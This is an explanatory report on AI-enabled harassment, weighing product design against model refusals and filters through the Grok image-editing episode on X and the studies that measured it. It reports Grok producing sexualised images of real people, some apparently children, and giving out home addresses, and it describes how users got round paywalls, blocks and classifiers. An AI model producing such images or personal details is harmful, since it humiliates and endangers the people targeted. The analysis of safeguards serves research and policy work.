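# Product design or model refusals: which does more to limit AI-enabled harassment

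## The layers between an abusive request and its target

AI-enabled harassment is the use of AI to humiliate, threaten, expose or impersonate another person. The best-known cases involve ordinary photographs turned into sexualised images. In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X had its built-in chatbot, Grok, make thousands of these. Elon Musk's company xAI owns both X and Grok. Much of the argument since has been about where the images should have been stopped: in the product, in the model, at the user's end or further up the supply chain.

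AI-enabled harassment has no settled definition. United Nations bodies treat it as part of technology-facilitated violence, which also has no legal or universally agreed definition, according to UNIDIR's *Tech-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (2026). UN Women's version covers any act that digital tools help to commit, aggravate or amplify and that is likely to cause physical, psychological, social or economic harm. ISD's *Definitional annex* (2026) uses a Canadian think tank's definition, under which harassment can be one racist or sexist comment or a long organised attack. The campaigner Anastasia Karagianni, interviewed in the Digital Freedom Fund's *Generative AI and Gender-Based Violence in Europe*, describes AI's role as mediating, amplifying or automating violence.

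AI-enabled harassment takes four main forms, and most discussions start with sexualised images. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) uses the term non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery (NSII) for AI-made sexualised depictions of a real person, produced or shared without that person's consent. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent.

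People also use AI to generate insults and threats. Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* reports that X users asked Grok for vulgar remarks about rival clubs, and it publicly posted about disasters in which people had died. *How AI Is Exacerbating Technology-Facilitated Violence Against Women and Girls* (Cerise, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) says that abusers use AI to write threats based on a victim's own words and data.

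AI can also doxx people by exposing their private details. Dupré's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* reports that the free web version of Grok gave out accurate home addresses with very little prompting. The last form of harassment is impersonation, for instance through a fake profile in someone's name. A bot can now keep up the impersonation in live conversation.

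### Affordances, friction, refusals and filters

An affordance is an action that a product's design makes possible or easy. The term comes from the psychologist James Gibson. *Affordances Theory* (Pan, 2026) gives the door handle and the smartphone button as everyday examples. For Gibson, an affordance exists whether or not anyone notices it, so a hidden door in a panelled wall still lets people through. Donald Norman, who brought the idea into design, cared more about what people perceive. If a chatbot will edit any photo a user uploads, the abuse is already an affordance in Gibson's sense, but an edit button under every photo in a feed suggests it to people who had not gone looking for it.

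Gibson also treated affordances as all or nothing. Pan points out that this doesn't account for a staircase that someone can climb only with great effort. That middle ground is called friction, which means any added step, cost or delay that makes an action less likely, such as a childproof cap on a medicine bottle or a subscription fee on an image tool.

Default visibility means who can see an AI output if the user changes no setting. A draft email is visible only to its writer by default, while a post on most social networks is public. People often misjudge which default applies. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot*, reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats, including sensitive medical questions.

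A refusal occurs when the model declines a request because of its training or instructions. When a researcher for a US privacy group asked four leading chatbots for someone's home address, all four declined, at least at first, according to EPIC's *Dear Chatbots, Don't Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing*. A filter is a separate check that blocks a request before it reaches the model, or an output before the user sees it. It can therefore stop harmful output even when the model has complied with the request.

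### From the tap to the target's screen

Suppose someone on a social platform sees a stranger's holiday photo and wants a sexualised version of it. Five layers could stop the request: the user, the product interface, the filter, the model and the distribution platform. Some of these layers apply at two points in the process.

1. The user decides to ask. What might stop a person here is the prospect of a lost account, a lawsuit or a prosecution.
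2. The product interface takes the request, or offers no way to make it. The owner has already settled who may call the AI, whether it accepts other people's photos, and whether the feature costs money.
3. A filter checks the words and the photo. ChatGPT's image tool has two checks at this point, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*: one language model screens the request before it goes to the image generator, and a second model, the monitor, examines all the text and images that go in.
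4. The model carries out the request, refuses it, or produces something milder.
5. A filter checks the finished image. In OpenAI's system the same monitor does this before the user sees anything.
6. The product interface delivers the image, either to the user alone or to everyone in a public thread, depending on the default visibility.
7. The distribution platform spreads the image, labels it, hides it or takes it down.

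The person in the photo becomes involved only at the last layer, reporting and removal, which can be slow. Fontana and colleagues describe an audit of X in which testers reported some images as non-consensual nudity and others as copyright violations. X promptly removed the images reported as copyright violations but removed none of the others over three weeks.

OpenAI calls the early check in step 3 an "upstream refusal", but by the definitions above it is a filter, since a separate system makes the decision. The distinction matters because the model and the filter can fail independently. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports separate results for each, using prompts the company wrote to provoke violations of every kind, from violence to sexual content. The standard mode produced a violating image in 22.0% of attempts. A slower "thinking" mode did so in 6.7%, because OpenAI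 had trained it to turn such requests into harmless pictures. The filters then caught 96.1% of the standard mode's violating images and 87.5% of the thinking mode's. As a result, a violating image got past every check in about 0.9% of attempts in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode.

A compliant model behind a good filter can look, from outside, just like a cautious model behind a worse one. The balance between model and filter also varies by subject. In OpenAI's tests of one of the Images 2.5 models, 87.7% of hateful prompts led to harmless pictures and the filters blocked another 11.9%. For sexual prompts, the figures were 10.4% and 89.1%. OpenAI ran these tests on its own deliberately difficult prompts, so the results don't show how often abuse succeeds in ordinary use. They do suggest that for sexual imagery, in this product at least, protection depends mostly on the filters.

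### How four steps became one

Making NSII used to take four separate steps, according to Fontana and colleagues. First, the abuser had to find a capable tool, usually a nudifier (an app, site or bot built to make people in photos appear undressed) or a specially adapted model. Next, they had to obtain a photo of the target and upload it. The tool then generated the image in private. Finally, the abuser had to distribute the image somewhere else. Each step took some effort or skill, and there was a gap between making the image and publishing it.

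The gaps gave different parties a chance to step in. An app store could drop the nudifier, the target could keep photos private, and a social network could reject the upload. None of them did so reliably, but because they were separate, one company's carelessness did not remove every chance to intervene.

An AI inside a social platform merges the steps between an abusive request and its target. On X, a user can call Grok's account into a public conversation (in-thread invocation), and Grok replies there. The target's photo is usually already on the platform, or the user attaches it to the reply. Generating the image also publishes it, so Fontana and colleagues describe production, distribution and targeting as a single act. Most chatbots, such as ChatGPT, normally answer in a private window, so a user who wants an audience has to post the image elsewhere.

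When the steps merge, the abuser no longer has a private draft to reconsider. The interface, filters, model and distribution platform also now have one owner, who can close the whole route or leave it all open.

Even so, the name "Grok" covers several layers. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses five news headlines about the episode to distinguish a family of models, the chatbot interface, X as the distribution channel, the app stores and a paywall. Ding and colleagues point out that one model can have several interfaces. When X limited the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers in January 2026, journalists found that free users could still reach the same capability through the Grok website, the mobile app and other parts of X. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) accordingly tested Grok on the app, the website and the X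 account. A finding about one of these need not hold for the others. Nudifying apps, the older route, are also still available, and Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 55 in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's.

### When "design" means guardrails

Some controls are hard to classify as either product design or model refusals, because the product's owner chooses them but they affect what the model will do.

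Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, counts nearly everything as design, including the choice of training data, the system prompt (standing instructions that the owner adds to every request), the hidden rewriting of users' prompts, and the checks on finished images. Salvaggio's best example is the image checks. Grok already had a detector that marked some pictures as unsuitable for work, so that viewers had to click to see them. The same detector could have blocked those pictures, but somebody decided to label them instead.

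Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* compares Grok's image generation to a product defect and blames the system's design. Its remedy, however, is control at the point of generation, with regulators governing what models can do. It too uses the language of product design to call for stronger refusals and filters.

The academic use of "refuse" adds to the confusion. *Theorizing Affordances* (Davis and Chouinard, 2016) holds that artefacts request, demand, allow, encourage, discourage and refuse. In that sense, an app with no upload button "refuses" every photo, though no model refusal is involved.

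One way to sort these cases is by whether the control has to judge the content of a request. A tool that edits only photos from the user's own account keeps out a stranger's picture without making that judgement, and a default that sends every result to a private window doesn't need to make it either. Both belong to product design in the narrow sense. A system prompt that forbids undressing people, or a check on the finished image, works only if a model correctly decides what the edit amounts to, so it belongs with refusals and filters, whoever wrote it. That judgement is often hard. In about three quarters of the NSII conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed on X, users combined two or more kinds of edit, and many of these edits would look innocuous on their own.

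Ding and colleagues describe AI companies adding "spicy" and "erotica" modes to their chatbots. These modes involve both product design and model refusals, because the switch is a product feature that anyone can find in a menu, and it changes which requests the model carries out.

Much of the disagreement over Grok is therefore narrower than it sounds. Critics who blame the design and those who blame the guardrails may have the same missing output check in mind. The real dispute is whether controls that work without judging the request would do more to limit harassment than better judgement would.

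### What a "main lever" might be

The best layer to change depends on the goal. If the goal is to reduce harm the most, the answer also depends on how harm is measured. Making every output private by default might sharply cut the number of people who see abusive images without cutting the number of images users make.

The best layer for preventing abuse could be the one where protection restricts legitimate users least. A model cannot tell from a request whether the person in the picture agreed, so, as Narayanan and Kapoor observe in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), it can only refuse nonconsensual synthetic intimate imagery by refusing all intimate imagery. Many developers accept that restriction.

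Or it could be the layer that is hardest to evade. Users can get round a country-by-country block with a VPN, a service that disguises their location, as Just Security points out. They can also get round a paywall on one interface by using another. The same layer may not be best on all three measures. Switching off photo editing for everyone on a platform would be very hard to evade there, but it would take the feature away from every harmless user, and an abuser could still go to a nudifier.

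Four views compete for the title. The design view is that abuse depends mostly on who can call the AI, whose photos it will edit and who sees the result; Narayanan and Kapoor give it a general basis when they argue that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. The guardrail view is that a system which will not produce the image does no harm wherever its owner puts it, so refusals and filters come first. (A reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, rejects any blanket rule and would choose the layer case by case.)

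On the user-responsibility view, the person who makes an abusive request is the wrongdoer, and the remedy is to penalize that person. X's safety team took this view when it warned that people who prompt Grok for illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload it, and in July 2026 xAI sued one of its users, as Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports.

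Proponents of the supply-chain view expect abuse to move to another tool when one closes, which is called displacement, so they look for ways to intervene among the suppliers that many tools share. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) traces a disproportionate share of sexual AI video to a handful of models that anyone can download and the few sites that distribute their variants. Ding and colleagues examine a broader range of eleven kinds of technology, from training datasets to payment processors.

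## Grok on X: what was switched on, what was restricted and what followed

Proponents of all four views cite the same few months on X, when Grok's owner changed both the product (who could edit a photo, and where) and the model and its filters (what an edit could show). Several changes came within days of each other, so it is easy to credit or blame the wrong one.

### Undressing requests before the button

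X users were asking Grok to undress people long before X added a button for editing photos. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI for *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, in The Washington Post. One person who worked with Grok's image generator told them that such requests were frequent from the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. That figure is one worker's impression, not a measured rate. Users also complained about the problem in public, and one X post in June 2025 drew more than 27 million views.

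xAI was also changing what the model learned. It had originally told several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed data, so as not to teach the chatbot to produce it. By the summer of 2025 that rule had changed, according to Siddiqui and colleagues, and the person on the image generator heard that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. The company had already asked the staff who help train Grok to sign a waiver accepting work with sexual and violent content. Users could not see any of this except through what Grok agreed to draw.

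In August 2025 xAI introduced a "spicy" mode for adult content in Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. xAI had developed the underlying image models to include the mode, as well as offering it as a product feature, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. The mode allowed full nudity on Grok's own website, according to the timeline in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that studies online platforms. On 15 August fifteen groups led by the Consumer Federation of America (2025) called for an investigation. Grok Imagine was then still a standalone app with some obstacles to using real photos, according to the federation's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026).

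By the autumn, xAI had image models that would make sexual pictures and an account on X that replied publicly. X had not yet put an editing tool next to other people's photos.

### Safety staffing and growth at xAI

Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. This number can mislead a little, because the team's job was to prevent major harms such as users building cyberweapons. A small group of senior leaders, who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour, was responsible for preventing other widespread harms. In early December, weeks before the editing tool reached X, three of them announced that they were leaving.

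X's own safety teams repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and they struggled to find out which xAI team to contact. X typically caught child sexual abuse material by matching uploads against a database of known illegal images, which would not contain images Grok had just made.

Musk promoted a new measure of success, "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to the chatbot. xAI released sexualised companion characters, and the Post obtained their instructions, which included holding users' attention for as long as possible.

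Much of the Post's account rests on anonymous former staff, and neither Musk nor xAI answered the paper's detailed questions. If the account is right, management had been warned and had a commercial reason to loosen the rules on sexual content in general. It does not establish that anyone designed the December tool to undress people. Virginia now makes a similar accusation in court. Its complaint says the companies saw a chance to profit from letting users make explicit deepfakes (Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*).

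### The December button and Musk's posts

X released its "edit image" feature to users on 29 December 2025, according to The Independent. Anyone with an account could now alter a real photo that someone else had posted. This change to the product interface removed the friction of using the standalone app.

AI Forensics found that requests to Grok's public account to undress people escalated throughout December. Its timeline includes a case from 28 December in which Grok sexualised two girls aged between 12 and 16.

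On 31 December Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, written for The New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted every image the Grok account posted before and after this. Their data came from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X. The account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times as many.

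The count covers all of Grok's public images, including harmless ones. The nine "before" days include 29 and 30 December, when the button was already available. The jump therefore came closer to Musk's posts than to the launch, although two days is not long for users to discover a new feature.

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that Grok's account acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" in the first days of January. The company's leaders were mostly talking about growth. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history without mentioning the images. Indicator counted at least 30 celebratory posts about Grok that Musk published or reshared on 7 and 8 January. Average daily downloads of the Grok app from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same period of December, according to figures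 from the research firm Sensor Tower cited by Siddiqui and colleagues. Nobody has established how many people came to make sexualised images and how many the publicity attracted for other reasons.

### Three estimates of the sexualised share

Conger and colleagues also estimated how many of Grok's images sexualised women. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, one to identify images containing women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. At least 41% met both criteria. Applying that share to the nine-day total gives 1.8 million sexualised images of women, which the reporters call a conservative figure.

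The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that researches online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly between 29 December and 8 January, and classified them with the help of AI (MLex, *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days*, 2026). CCDH counted an image as sexual if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual. By that definition, 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) were sexual, which implies about 3 million among all 4.6 million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* repeats the figures.

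CCDH's most quoted figure, an estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images that appear to show children, is based on 101 images in its sample. With so few, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and any mistakes about age would add to the uncertainty. Even 19,000 would be a very large number of such images for one account to publish in 11 days.

Most of the gap between the Times's 41% and CCDH's 65% comes from whom each counted. CCDH included men and children, while the Times looked only for women. The Independent reported that almost 2 million of CCDH's 3 million images showed women, which is about 43% of everything Grok posted in the period and very close to the Times figure. The two teams used different classifiers, so their similar results for women are decent evidence that neither estimate is far wrong.

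AI Forensics made the earliest of the three estimates. On 2 January, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images for *Grok Unleashed*, all generated by Grok between 25 December and 1 January for about 8,500 users. Bouchaud used a Google model to classify whether each image showed a person, their apparent age and gender, and whether they were in "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. By this measure, 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of the people in those images appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave the same proportions. About 2% of all the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud reviewed these by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young.

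Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned the Grok account. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. This matters little for a factual question, but when the request is for an edit, the photo usually belongs to another person. The sample included mentions of every kind, such as requests to check a fact, and only about a quarter or more were requests for images. The 95% figure therefore doesn't measure image abuse, though people often quote it as if it did.

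None of the three estimates measures how many of the people pictured had consented. SpaceDaily pointed this out about CCDH's report, and it also applies to the other two. Some of the 3 million images will show people who asked for them, or people who do not exist.

### The paywall and the technical block

X first restricted Grok on 8 January, according to the Times, or 9 January, according to most other reports, by limiting image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. This was a product change because it affected who could request images but not what Grok would generate. Subscribers could still generate images of strangers undressed, according to Futurism's running log, and Grok's website continued to produce far more graphic material for free.

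Conger and colleagues found that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images. Verified users, who had made 22% of the images in AI Forensics' data, now made virtually all of them. AI Forensics concluded that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability".

The second restriction, which X announced on 14 or 15 January, addressed the content of requests. X said it would no longer let anyone use the Grok account to make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It also made a narrower promise, that it would block such images where they are illegal and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. Outsiders cannot tell from Grok's behaviour whether the company retrained the model, rewrote its instructions or added a filter. Any of these would be a guardrail rather than product design in the narrow sense.

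Musk set out a similar rule in a post on 14 January, reproduced in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). With the adult setting on, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones, with variations by region. Such a rule is hard for the system to apply, since a photorealistic picture of an invented woman and one of a private individual can look alike.

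AI Forensics checked the Grok account again on 13 and 14 January and found that the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen from around half to below 10%. It took this as a sign that X had installed some safeguards. Since 13 January was before the announcement, either X had started tightening Grok before it said so, or the paywall had driven away many of the people making such requests, or both.

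The block had gaps from the start. Conger and colleagues found that Grok on X now largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in other close-fitting clothing. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that US users of the separate Grok app could still make the images that X had just forbidden. On 20 January AI Forensics reported on 2,000 conversations with Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity. Its brief does not explain how it chose them, so they are evidence of what Grok could still produce but not of how often.

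### The rate in February and March

All of these measurements stop within a week of the block. Fontana and colleagues collected the only large sample from the months that followed, and they had to do so without X's help. In late 2025 they had asked X for data under the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers a way to study systemic risks, but X refused.

From 19 February to 27 March 2026, the researchers used ten of their own accounts to collect Grok's conversations. At random times of day, the accounts visited the page that lists Grok's replies and saved the latest conversations, usually about twenty per visit. This approximates a random sample of Grok's public activity. The researchers collected just over 2 million conversations, and Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them. The images in 1,436 of these had disappeared before the analysis, which left 50,041 conversations.

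The researchers then used an open-source model that reads both text and images to check whether the user in each conversation had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person, and whether Grok had produced it. The model flagged 2,643 conversations as meeting both criteria. One researcher reviewed all of these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of all the conversations. They used a single reviewer to limit how many people had to look at the material.

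Consent was the hardest part to judge. In 57 of the confirmed conversations, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. In the other 1,469 (2.94%), the user was talking about someone else. The paper acknowledges that this test is weak, since a person can ask on a friend's behalf or pretend to be the subject.

The true figure could be somewhat higher. Fontana and colleagues argue that their model missed few cases, but they checked only 100 of the roughly 47,400 conversations it had classed as clean. If one in a hundred of those conversations was a missed case, there would be about 470 more cases and the rate would be 4%. Even if every vanished picture had been NSII, the rate would still have been below 6%.

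The abuse was spread over time, with a daily share usually in the low single digits and one peak slightly above 6%. Repeat requesters accounted for more than half of the confirmed images. The most common edits made clothing more revealing (60.4% of cases), replaced it with a sexualised outfit (54.1%) or removed it (42.2%). Most cases (85.9%) had a single target, and 80.9% of targets looked feminine. Private individuals made up an estimated 22.7% of targets, but this figure is rough because the model used to classify targets identified a person's public role correctly only 52% of the time.

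All of this happened after both January restrictions. X had said in mid-January that Grok's account would no longer put real people into revealing clothing. The sample began about five weeks later, and people were still getting Grok to do this in public throughout the five weeks it covers.

### Why 65% and 3% do not belong on one graph

The studies counted different things, so their results do not show that abuse on X fell from 65% of Grok's images to 3%.

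| Measurement | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December – 1 January | Image of any person in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December – 8 January | Image of any person in a sexual position, revealing clothing or suggestive fluid | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexual image containing a woman | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | Image of any person in minimal attire | Under 10% |
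| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February – 27 March | Conversation in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok made it | 2.94–3.05% |

If a user asks Grok to invent a woman and show her in a bikini on a beach, CCDH and AI Forensics would both count the picture, and the Times might, depending on its classifier. Fontana and colleagues would exclude it because the woman isn't real. If a user has Grok edit a photo of a real man to put him in a sexual pose with his clothes on, CCDH would count the result, as would Fontana and colleagues, but AI Forensics and the Times would not.

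The stricter definition would also have produced a lower figure in January, but nobody applied it then. Fontana and colleagues say that without earlier data they cannot tell whether the rate had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Only AI Forensics used the same definition before and after the January changes, so the drop it found, from 53% to under 10%, is the best available measure of the change. However, it compares a group of mostly free users with a group of almost entirely paying ones.

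All five percentages are shares of the images Grok made, so they also leave out the requests it refused. If users had tried ten times as often in March and Grok had refused nearly all of those requests, the 3% could have been the same. These figures can show that abusive images kept appearing, but not what share of requests for such images Grok fulfilled.

Fontana and colleagues sampled Grok's output without estimating its total, so the number of NSII images Grok posted that spring is unknown. The share of such images in a sample does not show how many there were overall, because three percent of a very large number of pictures can include more abuse than half of a small number.

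### Checks from June to December 2026

The later evidence comes from spot checks. In June, WIRED found that dozens of sexualised images and videos made with Grok Imagine were still online. They showed celebrities and at least one member of the US Congress, and some looked photorealistic. Some of the material became unavailable after WIRED asked about it, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the report.

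WIRED also tried the offending requests on other companies' systems. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked them, while Google's Gemini gave mixed results. Rivals had also declined similar requests when Reuters tested them. Because WIRED used requests that had already succeeded on Grok, the comparison makes Grok look worse than a neutral set would. It does show that other companies' guardrails could block these particular requests.

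In preliminary findings that month, Canada's privacy commissioner said that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by failing to build in protections from the outset, and that there was no evidence yet that the new limits worked.

X, xAI and Grok were all part of SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp, within Musk's rocket company, by the autumn, according to Stanciuc's *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (2026). Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, and New Mexico had followed by 1 December, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

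X's safety team replied to the first two suits the same day. It said that people had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and that the company had since tightened Grok Imagine, which should now refuse explicit images of minors or of real people. The claim about circumvention fits poorly with AI Forensics' finding from the winter that plain requests were enough. The restriction on explicit images is narrower than the January promise, because a real person in a bikini falls under "revealing clothing" but is not obviously "explicit". Many of the edits that Fontana and colleagues recorded are of this kind.

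In the newest test, Virginia says its investigators tried Grok shortly before filing its case and got inconsistent results, Popular AI reports. The courts have not yet weighed that evidence, which includes no failure rate. Inconsistent results would be expected from a safeguard that judges each request separately and sometimes gets it wrong.

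## The view that product design is the main lever

Any safeguard that has to judge each request will let some abuse through. Supporters of the design view conclude that X should have focused less on which image requests Grok would refuse, and more on who could use it, whose photos it would edit and where the results appeared. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the most general argument for this view, though they were writing mainly about phishing, disinformation and bioweapons.

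### Why a model cannot tell use from misuse

*AI safety is not a model property* starts from the premise that whether an output does harm usually depends on what someone does with it. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a phishing email. The text urges the recipient to click a link before a deadline, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the web page that the link opens.

Their next premise is that the model usually has no access to that part, because an attacker can ask for the email without mentioning the web page. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, extends this to an attacker who splits the job into pieces, such as scanning social media profiles, picking targets and writing personal messages. None of the pieces is malicious alone, and only the attacker's own software contains the whole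 plan. A model that reliably refused to help with phishing would have to refuse to write persuasive emails.

The 2025 essay rejects telling the model more about its user as a fix, because the model would need wide access to personal information to judge anyone's intent. That would break a basic rule of computer security, that each part of a system should have only the access it needs, and it would create a new way for private data to leak.

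Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They also think reviewing accounts after the fact is easier than judging requests one at a time, since an account may have made hundreds of requests.

"Outside the model" covers more than product design, because it also includes filters and distribution platforms. The case for product design therefore needs one more step, which is that a filter given only the request and the picture has as little information about the wider situation as the model does. Narayanan and Kapoor don't state this explicitly, but it follows from their premises.

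### One edit, two photographs

Indicator reported that while the undressing requests were spreading on X, adult performers asked Grok to undress their own pictures, hoping to profit from the attention. Other users asked for the same edit to pictures of strangers. That was abuse rather than self-promotion, but the requests could be identical word for word.

The original version of Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* listed nonconsensual intimate imagery among the exceptions to the rule in its title, as content that is bad however it is used. After a reader pointed out that a model can't detect consent, Narayanan and Kapoor corrected the text to call such imagery "an excellent example" of the rule. They added that it is still worthwhile for models to refuse to make any nudes, because people lose much less than they would if models refused to write emails.

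That trade-off gets worse as more edits are forbidden. Fontana and colleagues found that users also changed the target's pose or the camera angle (20.2% of cases) and added props or visual effects (25.5%). They expect checks that look only for nudity or sexual keywords to miss much of the abuse. But a rule broad enough to refuse every change of clothes or pose would also block fancy dress, fashion mock-ups and much ordinary retouching.

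A product can use information that isn't in the request. X, for example, has a record of which account posted a photo and which account asked for the edit. Limiting users to pictures from their own accounts would let the performers keep editing their own photos while stopping most strangers from doing so, although someone might still upload a stolen photo.

### Tool, target and audience in one place

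Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, reached a similar view through research on AI-generated child abuse material. In Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI*, she says abusers used to have to combine several services, whereas Grok is "vertically integrated: a one-stop shop". The abuser tags Grok in a reply to a woman's post, and the picture appears where she is bound to see it.

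That last detail makes this an argument about harassment in particular. Pfefferkorn separates people who use nudify apps for their own gratification from those who post the results to humiliate a woman or drive her out of public life. Someone who wants to humiliate a woman needs her to see the picture and would prefer that others see it too. On X, users could make the picture and show it to both her and an audience on the same platform. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, made a similar comparison in The New York Times in January 2026, saying that earlier nudifying tools had never had such distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform.

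Pfefferkorn also told Padilla, in *Will Musk's Grok Be Held Accountable for Flood of Sexualized, Fake Images*, that X could simply have disabled the feature, as any other company would when a feature goes badly wrong, and then worked out what had happened. This may be the best practical argument for design, because switching off a button takes no retraining or classifier, and nobody can get around it by rewording a request. X's attempt to make Grok refuse was still failing some of the time in late March.

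Even so, she doesn't rely on design alone. In a PBS interview with Landers, Cuevas and Craig, she called for a legal safe harbour for people who test image models. US law makes no exception for research on illegal imagery, so developers risk prosecution if they try to make their own model produce it in order to fix the weakness. Her proposal would improve refusals and filters. She also warned that effective safeguards are hard to build even in good faith, since users keep finding ways round them. Her support for testing is consistent with her view on design, because a model can be worth testing properly even if putting it in everyone's replies is a bad idea.

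### "Misogyny by design"

Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University who studies image-based sexual abuse, calls what happened on X "misogyny by design". In *Grok*, an interview for Dazed magazine (Waite, 2026), she said the abuse was "entirely predictable" and that the most basic risk assessment would have identified it. She said it happened because Musk and X had deliberately given their chatbot weaker guardrails than rival products have.

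The choice she describes is therefore about refusals and filters, despite the word "design". Jenkins (2026), in *Recess*, applies McGlynn's phrase to product features as well. X put an edit button on every public post and gave the people who had posted the pictures no way to opt out. Jenkins also notes that X shares revenue with premium accounts that have more than 2,000 active followers and five million impressions over three months, so a picture that shocks people can earn its poster money. Jenkins proposes gender impact assessments, independent safety audits, and a role for victims and specialists in gender-based violence before launch. Any of these could lead a company to change the product, the model or both.

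Other critics use the word "design" just as loosely. In *AI corporations creating abuse images is not an inevitability*, written for the campaign group Digital Rights Watch, Thorpe (2026) makes a point about the product, that Grok's users don't need to download a separate app. Thorpe also compares Grok with image generators whose makers restrict their output, and calls Musk's failure to do the same "an active design choice". Salvaggio, whose list of design decisions runs from training data to output checks, says that Grok "could easily refuse to harass women".

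If "design" covers everything a company decides, the term can't help anyone choose between changing the product and changing the model. The broad meaning makes sense when assigning blame, which is mostly what concerns McGlynn and Salvaggio. X said that its users were responsible, and it is fair to answer that the company controlled both the button and the model, and neglected them. That answer shows that X could have prevented much of the abuse, but not that a different product would have prevented more than a stricter model, and McGlynn's phrase is poor evidence for that claim.

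### What the safety-by-design programmes ask for

Thorn, a US non-profit that builds technology to protect children, drew up *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) with the organisation All Tech Is Human. Companies including Stability AI and Hugging Face took part. Its principle is that companies should reduce risks while they develop, release and maintain a system, instead of adding safeguards after something goes wrong. Thorn estimates the impact of each recommended measure as "significant" or "incremental".

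| Measure | Where it acts | Thorn's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove child abuse material from training data | Model | Significant |
| Keep pictures of children out of training data that contains adult sexual content | Model | Significant |
| Test models for abusive capabilities before release | Model | Significant |
| Screen requests and outputs | Filter | Significant |
| Let users report abusive output inside the product | Product interface | Significant |
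| Show a warning when someone asks for abuse material | Product interface | Incremental |
| Launch to small groups first | Product interface | Incremental |
| Require a login for high-risk uses | Product interface | Future opportunity, not rated |

The product measures have the lowest ratings, except for the reporting tool, which helps only after the system has produced something. The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, but they show that a leading programme with "design" in its name gives most weight to models and filters.

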